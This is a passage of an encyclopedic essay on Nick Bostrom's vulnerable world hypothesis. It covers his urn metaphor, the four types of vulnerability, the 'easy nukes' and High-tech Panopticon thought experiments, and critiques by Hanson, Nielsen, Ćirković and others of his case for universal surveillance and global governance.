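# The Vulnerable World Hypothesis and Permanent Preventive Surveillance

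## What the vulnerable world hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the view that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at stopping dangerous acts and conflicts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, named the hypothesis and gave it its standard form in 2019. It has drawn attention mostly because he inferred from it that a general defence would require real-time monitoring of everyone and strong global governance.

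In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where the balls are possible ideas, discoveries and inventions. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that technology policy has been especially careful or wise. Balls cannot be put back once drawn. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, someone will eventually draw it.

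Bostrom concedes that the urn metaphor is crude. Inventors get clues about how harmful a technology will be before they develop it, and one invention can lead to others. He also counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technologies, so any of them could be a black ball.

### The exact statement

In its precise form the hypothesis is a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has "sufficiently" left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is the present world order, and it has three features:

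1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
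3. Diverse motivations. People and states have a wide and recognizably human range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations have long described the world as anarchic because no authority stands above states. Bostrom's term "semi-anarchic default condition" also covers the limited control that states have over people within their borders. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. Societies can live with that so long as one murderer can kill only a few people, and the hypothesis concerns what happens if new technology removes that limit.

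The apocalyptic residual matters because threats of punishment do not deter it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion. He cites no measurement for the figure. He guesses that halving the residual would cut the risk from such people by only 5 or 10 per cent. For example, suppose the residual numbers 10,000, and a new weapon would need somewhere between one and 10,000 willing users to devastate civilization, with each factor of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the residual averts disaster only if the weapon needs between 5,000 and 10,000 users. On a logarithmic scale, that covers about 0.3 of the four factors of ten between one and 10,000, or 7.5 per cent of the cases.

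Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. The Great Depression fell well short of the economic threshold, since it probably shrank the world economy by no more than 15 per cent, and most of the lost output returned before the decade was over. Bostrom also names a variant of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction. He chose the lower threshold because his concern is whether the default outcome is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures, and he thinks a catastrophe well short of extinction could be.

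A vulnerability opens when the dangerous capability arrives and closes when protective technology makes the damage tolerable or people lose the capability. Civilization is not necessarily doomed in the meantime, because the world can be "stabilized", Bostrom's term for changing its political order enough to keep the vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. If no protective technology is possible and people never lose the capability, the world is permanently vulnerable.

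If leaving the default condition "sufficiently" just means leaving it far enough to avert devastation, then the "unless" clause is true by definition and doesn't specify how far that is. The substance of the hypothesis is its prediction that continued invention will lead to devastation if policing, diplomacy and human motives stay roughly as they are now.

### Four separate claims

Bostrom takes a different attitude to each of four claims that people often conflate when discussing the paper: that the hypothesis is true, that it may be true, that a general defence would need mass surveillance if it were true, and that governments should build such surveillance.

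Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and says that settling it is not the paper's main purpose. He does think that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. A reader who leans towards thinking it false can still accept the rest of the paper.

Most of the argument is about what a defence would need, and it works by elimination. Bostrom sees four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or make global governance effective. Halting technological development would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in itself. Changing motives would require reducing the apocalyptic residual almost to nothing. That leaves policing and governance. He thinks narrower precautions,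 such as background checks in certain laboratories, are worth having, but they protect against only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time.

The vulnerable world hypothesis could be true without justifying universal surveillance. Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, according to whether the harm comes from individuals, powerful states, the sum of many small acts or accident. A black ball could be a weapon that only great powers can build, and he grants that stronger domestic surveillance might do nothing against that danger or even aggravate it. Universal monitoring becomes necessary only if the threat comes from individuals or small groups, or if governments want a general defence against every kind of black ball before they know which kind they will meet. Bostrom states the requirement without qualification in his summary for policymakers, but in the body of the paper he writes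 that such surveillance "may thus be necessary" when individuals can cause mass destruction.

Bostrom claims only that governments have a *pro tanto* reason to build preventive surveillance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He names several ways in which surveillance and world government could go wrong, such as protecting despots from rebellion and making citizens afraid to voice unpopular opinions, and he declines to judge whether they would be desirable on balance.

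That restraint is genuine, but the paper's effect is not neutral. Bostrom acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the downsides, because he considers them already well known. He also argues that waiting for a clear danger could mean waiting too long, because a reliable system would take years to build. Readers who are persuaded by the point about timing may move from "needed if the hypothesis is true" to "build it now" without weighing the downsides, a task he leaves to others.

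### Earlier versions

The worry behind the hypothesis is much older than its name. The reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong traces an early expression of it to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who spoke in the House of Lords less than four months after the bombing of Hiroshima. According to Hansard (1945), the parliamentary record, Russell told the peers that atomic bombs would soon become more destructive and cheaper. He also described how an atomic bomb might set off a far more violent explosion by fusing hydrogen, seven years before the first test of such a device. He then asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself.

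Russell argued that war had to end, since making it rare would not be enough. He had no faith in paper prohibitions, arguing that nobody could enforce them and that a state seriously considering war would lose more by obeying them than by cheating. He wanted an international body that alone held atomic weapons and was strong enough to fight a great power, and he expected it to become "a self-perpetuating system". This is the global governance half of Bostrom's remedy, though Russell had only states in mind. The next speaker, Viscount Maugham, raised an objection that still applies. He thought it impossible to guard against all future inventions, and held that governments could deal only with the secrets they already knew about.

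Ten years later the mathematician John von Neumann, who had contributed to the work at Los Alamos, wrote about the dangers of technology as a whole. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that industrial societies had always relied on room as a safety factor. Faster machines and communications had enlarged the area that human undertakings affected more than they had shortened the undertakings themselves. For two centuries, more territory and more political integration had absorbed the strain, but now the effects had reached the size of the earth. He therefore saw the crisis as inherent in technology's relation to geography and political organization, rather than the result of a particular accident or error. The only safeguard he could name, in a passage that *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces, was a long sequence of small, correct decisions,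 made day to day or year to year.

Around the turn of the century, writers began to warn that individuals and small groups might cause catastrophes. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike nuclear weapons, might not require rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone could enable small groups to cause mass destruction. He called for relinquishing the most dangerous lines of research. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100 without a serious setback, and he also warned of the harm a few people might do with biotechnology, through malice or error.

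Earlier writers had already expressed the fear behind the hypothesis and suggested that safety might require world government. The usual view, given in LessWrong's entry, is that they neither defined the idea precisely nor analysed it rigorously. Bostrom set a threshold for devastation and described the world order that would have to change. He also put Russell's warring states and Joy's small groups into one framework, and asked what would protect against inventions that nobody has yet imagined. Maugham had thought such protection impossible, but Bostrom thinks it may be possible, though it would require surveillance and global governance on an unprecedented scale.

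### Existential security and the long reflection

Bostrom's paper is about getting through the danger. The usual source on what should come afterwards is *The Precipice* (2020) by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had long discussed these risks with Bostrom. Ord writes about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse, or inescapable dystopia. He proposes a three-phase strategy: reach existential security, undertake a "long reflection", and then achieve humanity's potential.

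*What is existential security?* quotes Ord's book, which defines existential security as a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Staying low is the harder condition. Ord points out that a steady risk of 1 per cent per century would give humanity only another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead shrank by a tenth each century, from 1 per cent to 0.9 and then 0.81, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be just over 90 per cent. *What is existential security?* adds that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were minute. Either way, existential security needs lasting safeguards. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, uses the term differently, to mean a framework for security policy that puts the survival of humankind at its centre.

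Next comes the long reflection, in which humanity, its survival assured, would take time to work out which kind of future is best. In a passage quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord hopes for a final answer, which would be the true one if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise the one people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even convergence is impossible, the aim would be to reconcile the remaining views as well as possible. He guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on this before anyone makes major irreversible changes. He described the process to Andy Fitch, who interviewed him about the book, as a public conversation that people could join or ignore, on questions such as how far humans should alter their own bodies and whether they want one unified future or many different ones.

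Ord writes that reflection could begin now without harm, but that the urgent task is to reach safety and "The rest can wait." The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Precipice* objects that the book itself raises ethical and philosophical debates that cannot wait. The objection is especially strong for surveillance, because deciding how closely to watch everyone is already a decision about values, and Ord, by putting safety first, would have it made before the reflection begins.

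Bostrom's stabilization also differs from Ord's security. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would count as devastation for Bostrom, yet humanity might recover from it and keep its long-term potential. Conversely, a world government that monitored everyone and could never be removed might permanently prevent devastation and still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Ord acknowledged this risk when he told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way without anyone noticing.

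Achieving safety first and reflecting second is therefore harder than it sounds. If some vulnerability proves permanent, the measures against it can never safely stop, and the unhurried conversation that Ord imagines would have to take place under them. It is unclear whether anyone could ever declare the first stage finished, or how free people would then be to change their minds about what they value.

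## Thought experiments: from easy bombs to universal monitoring

The case for a security regime that might never end rests largely on imagined situations. Bostrom does not number his premises, but his argument for surveillance runs as follows:

1. If invention continues, someone may find a way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction easily.
2. A few people would use it, whatever the penalty.
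3. Narrower measures, such as secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment, would not reliably stop all of those people.
4. Authorities could stop nearly all of them by watching everyone closely and intervening at once, provided that every state took part.
5. Such a system would take years to build, and the danger might give only hours or days of warning.

He concludes that governments have a reason to build the system before they know of any technology that requires it.

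### The "easy nukes" story

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to make one, such as sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

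In this version of history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret. Few other physicists will stop publishing if he gives no reason, but giving the reason would spread the secret. Suppose he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt of the danger, as they did in reality, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without creating an information hazard, which Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Expelled students and professors speculate about the reason, and some work it out. A few reveal it to impress their friends, and an opponent of the ban may publish it in protest. Meanwhile, scientists in other countries discover it independently.

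Secrecy fails here mainly because so many people are involved. If 100 people know the secret and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. With 500 people, the chance is over 99 per cent.

The government could try to remove the ingredients instead. Civilization cannot do without metal, but police could confiscate window panes and batteries. People would hide some, and broken glass would lie about the landscape for years. Bostrom expects nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens to destroy many cities. To enforce the bans, the authorities would use on-the-spot executions, paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put a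 bomb together any more. The knowledge of how to make one survives, so any later society that relearns how to make glass and electricity faces the same danger.

The story is convincing about what would happen if bombs were that easy to make. Secrecy, research bans and confiscation would fail, for reasons that readers can check against what they know of students, officials and spies. A thought experiment can establish that a situation would call for a certain remedy, but not how likely the situation is. Bostrom stipulated a weapon that destroys cities, ingredients that everyone owns and no defence, and ordinary remedies fail because of those stipulations. They work much better if the physics is different. Real nuclear weapons need materials that governments can guard, and as far as anyone knows, no group other than a state has ever possessed one.

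### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, the world would count as vulnerable. The remedy is preventive policing, with global governance to deal with states that refuse to do it. Bostrom compares a country that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says it would endanger everyone else far more.

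The danger in a Type-2a vulnerability comes from powerful states with an incentive to attack. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". From the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had reasonably secure means of retaliation, chiefly missile submarines that an attacker could not expect to find, so neither could gain by striking first. He imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, warheads were so fragile that one explosion could destroy many others, and missile launches were very hard to detect. Either side could then have struck first and survived relatively unscathed, or at least believed it could, and mutual fear could have started a war. The remedy is a global authority able to order disarmament and inspect for cheating, perhaps with an arsenal of its own.

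Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance might aggravate this danger because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's skill at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he does not expect that benefit to outweigh the danger unless states also have a reliable way to settle their disputes.

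In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the planet is on course to warm by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3, fossil fuels are cheaper, and clean energy is harder to develop. States would have to agree on limits and enforce them, but they would not need to watch everyone in real time, because emissions take years to build up, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment. Bostrom describes an exception, a "runaway mob" that keeps growing and kills anyone who refuses to join. An invention that let criminal organizations expand in a similar way might require much closer social control.

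A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk of accident. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. In 1942 Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. The world was lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not in the earlier one about the atmosphere. Bostrom's clearer example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle physics experiment turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists give this a negligible chance, though their analysis could contain an error too.

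The obvious remedy for hidden accidents is more caution and better risk assessment. Bostrom defines this type of vulnerability so that even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits exceeded the risks. Universal surveillance and world government would therefore not avert such an accident unless the new institutions also happened to judge risks better. By his own definitions, his general defence does not reliably cover this type, and he claims only that the two measures together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities".

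The case for universal surveillance therefore depends almost entirely on the first type, and so largely on whether mass destruction is likely to become easy.

### Whether to expect easy destruction

The economist Robin Hanson took up this question in 2018, after a draft of the paper appeared, in a post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on his blog Overcoming Bias. Many people in the technology industry were then warning that guns, bombs, germs and computer hacking allowed ever smaller groups to do ever more damage. Hanson replied that he had not yet seen data showing such a trend for any of these harms. In support, he later cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also cited Anders Sandberg, an Oxford colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality.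 The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. A commenter on the post objected that lethality per dollar is a poor guide, since thieves do not pay for the weapons they steal.

The data Hanson requests would be a good test of whether the world is already becoming more vulnerable. They would be a weaker test of the hypothesis itself, because a black ball could make the world vulnerable suddenly. In the "easy nukes" story, a chart of the damage done by lone attackers up to 1932 would look exactly like the real one. But anyone who makes this argument can no longer use past trends as evidence, so the probability of a black ball becomes a matter of judgement.

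Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law", a legal saying that rules written with extreme cases in mind tend to work badly in ordinary ones. He feared the same for policy built on unlikely catastrophes, and doubted that anyone could weigh those catastrophes against the extreme scenarios in which more governance causes the disaster. This is a strong objection to acting on the "easy nukes" story alone. It has less force against Bostrom's stated conclusion that the danger is one reason among several, but it makes that reason hard to weigh.

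The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more inclined to take the danger seriously. He points out that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity, while the American B83 bomb cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. He also argues that a simple arrangement of matter could be catastrophic even though chance has never produced it. Chance produces only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, even over billions of years, whereas people who understand the science can search among those most likely to be dangerous.

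Nielsen describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating, to show how a world could be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it. Fire would be almost unknown there, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to produce a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight across the planet. Only advances in chemistry that made this disaster easy to cause would reveal the danger. Under the rival view, which Nielsen calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", inventors are extremely unlikely ever to develop capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world order stays as it is. He sees a range of positions between the two hypotheses. His examples show that a vulnerable world is physically conceivable,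 but not whether humanity lives in one.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), objects to Bostrom's urn model itself. He thinks it suspicious to model invention as a blind draw and then deal with the results by policing. He thinks people could study the "tech tree", the network of technologies that make other technologies possible, and find the dangerous branches in advance. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about giving up technologies to a driver's despair when his car breaks down. A good mechanic does not know all of a modern car's tens of thousands of parts, but he knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Ćirković believes people can always map technology in a similar way, because engineers develop it through steps that they can state and justify in terms of neighbouring technologies. He suggests starting with formal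 methods, already used in aerospace research, that rank technologies on many conflicting criteria and allow for imprecise judgements.

Ćirković anticipates the reply that the space of possible technologies is too large to map. He cites Auguste Comte, who declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright, who said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković therefore places the burden of proof on the sceptic. But the examples also count against him, because both men were well placed to judge what was possible and were wrong, as was Rutherford in 1933, the day before Szilard's walk.

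*Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), quotes Nassim Nicholas Taleb's remark that a Stone Age forecaster who could describe the wheel would already know how to build one, which partly explains why future technologies are hard to predict. The paper responds to a philosopher who had used a similar point to dismiss concern about AI that surpasses humans. Häggström accepts that prediction is difficult, but argues that by the philosopher's reasoning, Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter to Roosevelt had no rational basis, since nobody had yet built a nuclear weapon. This suggests that we can usefully predict some future technologies, though probably not all of them. Bostrom's argument requires only that some black balls go unnoticed.

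A good map of black balls would also be an information hazard if describing an invention in detail is most of the work of making it. Nielsen recounts that the weapons designer Ted Taylor once hinted in an interview at how simple a crude bomb would be for anyone who had the nuclear material. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Anyone who drew Ćirković's map would have to keep parts of it secret, and would face Szilard's problem again.

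### How many people would do it

Even a weapon that is very easy to make needs someone willing to use it. Ruining civilization would defeat the aims of most people who kill for a cause, and governments can sometimes deter them or bargain with them. Fewer people want destruction for its own sake, and they may be less capable and have fewer allies. They would also need the knowledge and materials to make the weapon.

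Bostrom answers that people may be willing to cause mass destruction without holding an apocalyptic creed. He lists ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as other motives, and adds that one spectacular attack would give everyone the idea. In "easy nukes", users need no skill or allies by stipulation, so the objection fails there. It is stronger for technologies that are harder to use. If one person in a million is willing, as he guesses, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide, and if only one in a thousand of them has the necessary skill, eight remain. Eight ruined cities would be an unprecedented horror, but would probably fall short of his threshold for devastation. If each of the eight could release a pathogen that killed billions, their small number would hardly reduce the danger.

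Ćirković adds that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed membership, so policy can enlarge or shrink it. He proposes a "Ye Wenjie effect", in which totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the residual. The name comes from a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, surveillance that drifted towards totalitarian rule could create more of the people it was meant to stop. The mechanism is plausible, but his main illustration is fictional and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. He grants that in an unlucky world something like Bostrom's surveillance could still be necessary.

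### Eliminating the alternatives

Even if the technology is possible and some people would use it, Bostrom still has to show that nothing less than universal monitoring would be enough.

He rejects a general halt to invention but favours restraint in particular fields. For example, he would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for weapons. He also recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The order in which inventions arrive can matter even if they all arrive eventually. But changing the order only delays the danger if protection is much harder to achieve than destruction, or if attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

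Changing people's motives would help most with rival states, where only a few governments matter. "Safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Motives are harder to change on the scale that "worse global warming" would require. Bostrom imagines an act that saves whoever does it some share of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half of humanity. Making people altruistic enough to hold out until the saving reached 2 per cent would avert disaster only if the saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent. Even a very large change in motives might achieve nothing against a Type-1 weapon that needed only one willing user.

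The other measures fail for simpler reasons. Secrecy does not prevent rediscovery. Governments can restrict rare materials but not common ones. Deterrence does not stop the apocalyptic residual. One laboratory's caution does little good if less careful laboratories later do the same work.

Bostrom's reasoning is flawed because he holds surveillance to a lower standard than the alternatives. He tests them mostly one at a time and rejects each because some imaginable technology would defeat it. Yet he admits that surveillance would work only if preparations took long enough, were visible to watchers and looked different from permitted behaviour. He claims that existing technology, used to the full, could stabilize "a considerable chunk" of the Type-1 range. A weapon that someone could assemble in two minutes from kitchen objects might lie outside that chunk. Monitoring is therefore also a partial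 measure, though probably a broader one than the others, and the elimination argument does not show that it would work better than several narrower measures combined.

It is also hard to monitor for inventions that nobody has yet imagined, because cameras can record anything but the software that reviews the recordings needs some description of what to look for. Once a new danger appeared, the operators would have to learn what preparing it looks like and update the system everywhere, which would spread at least part of the dangerous knowledge.

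### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed around the clock.

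A "freedom officer" there watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Only the few who carry on after repeated warnings are arrested. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Encryption doesn't prevent the monitoring, because the cameras record what people type and what is on their screens.

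The design includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the software sends an anonymized video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten of them vote for further investigation. In another, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear tags. This would be far less intrusive, but it depends on identifying dangerous people in advance. Bostrom deliberately chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be used.

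Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on how one measures GDP. Output can be converted into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for what money buys locally and so raises the figure for poorer countries. The table shows the share of world GDP that $140 a head would take on each measure.

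| Year | Market exchange rates | Purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.24% | 0.82% |
| 2019 | 1.24% | 0.78% |
| 2025 | 0.96% | 0.54% |

The 2018 and 2019 figures combine output from the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) with population from Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* table. The 2025 figures use output per head from Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). So when Bostrom published the paper, his claim was true at purchasing power parity but slightly too low at market rates, where 1 per cent of GDP was about $113 a head. Countries buy cameras and computer chips at world prices, so market rates are the better guide to those costs, while purchasing power parity better reflects the cost of local staff.

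By 2025 the claim held on both measures. The IMF projects world output of $126.3 trillion at market rates for 2026, so the claim would still hold this year for any population below 9 billion. But much of the change is due to inflation. Worldometer's figures show output per head rising by about 16 per cent in current dollars between 2019 and 2023, but by only 6 per cent after inflation. A system that cost $140 a head in 2019 prices would probably still take more than 1 per cent of world output at market rates.

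More important than these differences, the $140 is a price at which Bostrom says the system would be affordable, not an estimate of its cost. He expects cheaper cameras, storage and computing to bring the system within that budget, which would pay for few human monitors. Staffing one monitoring post every hour of the week takes a little over four full-time workers. If each earned the world's average output per head, about $14,550 in 2025, wages for the post would come to some $61,000 a year. At $140 a head, it would take the entire budget for 440 people to cover those wages, leaving nothing for tags, data centres or police. The system is therefore affordable only if software can screen out almost all of the data without human help.

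Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would probably save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. But his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone strongly opposes. A government that justified the expense by savings on routine policing would have planned from the start for function creep, the use of a monitoring system beyond its original purpose.

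### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom thinks it would be unsafe to wait until a real threat comes into view before acting, because negotiations take time even when everyone accepts the danger. His main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament, even though getting rid of most of their weapons would have reduced the risk and saved a great deal of money.

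States might have very little time to respond to a Type-1 technology. For example, a leading biology laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to kill on a vast scale. States would then have hours or days to act, far too little time to start building a monitoring system. Public support would also tend to come too late. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but the will to act might never form before an attack.

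As a compromise, Bostrom proposes building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that even an idle system would make oppression more likely, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that such an "architecture of surveillance" would be hard to dismantle once it existed. To limit the danger, Bostrom suggests a form of structured transparency, in which the system would run only with the permission of several independent parties and would show each official only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

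The standby plan suits some threats much better than others. It could work against a weapon like "easy nukes", where the first attacks would be terrible but survivable and the authorities could then switch the system on. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, they would have to recognize the threat and switch the system on before the first release. When the attack itself is the first sign of the technology, a standby system is no better than none, and the reasoning about short warnings favours a system that is always running.

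An idle system would also be hard to make reliable, since engineers would have to run the software on real people to learn how well it distinguished plotters from innocent people such as gardeners and chemistry teachers. This would require regular trials, so the system would operate part-time even on standby. Bostrom describes when authorities would have to increase surveillance, but not how they would decide that it was safe to reduce it again.

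## Moral and political argument: is the remedy worse than the danger?

A system that watches everyone gives enormous power to whoever runs it. To justify it, supporters have to show that it would prevent something worse than it might cause. Critics most fear a world tyranny that nobody can remove.

### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom agrees with critics that surveillance could protect despots and discourage unpopular opinions. He adds that it could let a ruling ideology or an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, because people with unusual habits or beliefs could no longer stay anonymous.

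World government would reduce useful competition between states and be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the regime might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A world government would also be more remote from its citizens than national governments are, so some might see it as less legitimate, and it could drift from the public interest more easily.

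In a note, Bostrom considers rulers who devastate civilization by killing much of their own population. Today that would usually set off revolts and wreck the economy, but AI police and robot workers could remove both restraints. He thinks the same inventions would also weaken the motive, since a ruler with unbeatable police would not need to kill opponents, and an automated economy could keep everyone comfortable at little cost. This is somewhat reassuring about rulers who would kill for advantage, but the argument doesn't apply to those who would kill out of conviction.

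Bostrom also lists benefits unrelated to black balls. With less crime, states would have less need for harsh punishments, and global governance could prevent wars and reduce military spending.

Bostrom's argument doesn't require the new order to be legitimate. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. Many people who would accept a world federation would reject rule by a single superpower.

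### His two replies

Bostrom first replies that a surveillance project can carry a risk of totalitarianism without raising the overall risk, if it prevents a worse project. For example, a government with no monitoring system might respond to a catastrophe by locking up everyone who, based on unreliable indicators, had more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this could work. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster will provoke a hurried surveillance programme, and half of such programmes end in tyranny. The chance of tyranny is then 10 per cent even if nobody builds a surveillance system now. A careful system that carried a 4 per cent risk of tyranny, and made the hurried one unnecessary, would lower that chance.

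The weak point is the assumption that the careful system would make the hurried one unnecessary. A panicking government might take over the careful system and remove its safeguards. Bostrom notes that officials could also subvert a well-meant project while setting it up, that its flaws might appear only after a period of normal use, and that other countries might copy it without the democratic safeguards.

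His second reply is that protection against weapons that individuals could use might be worth some extra risk of tyranny. This is true if the protection is large enough and the extra risk small enough, but he estimates neither.

### A libertarian's difficulty

Michael Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, until recently knew of no very strong argument against libertarianism. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he describes one that he finds hard to answer and asks readers for help. He chose the title to attract clicks, and he sees no interesting case for concentration camps or censorship, but he does see one for "a pretty intrusive state".

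Huemer expects technology to keep becoming more powerful, cheaper and easier to use, and to remain usable for bad ends as well as good ones. An airliner can carry hundreds of people a long way only because it holds a great deal of energy, which the hijackers of 11 September 2001 used to kill. If these trends continue for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily. Huemer assumes only that people are diverse, not that they are evil, so among 8 billion people someone will think that ending the world is a good idea.

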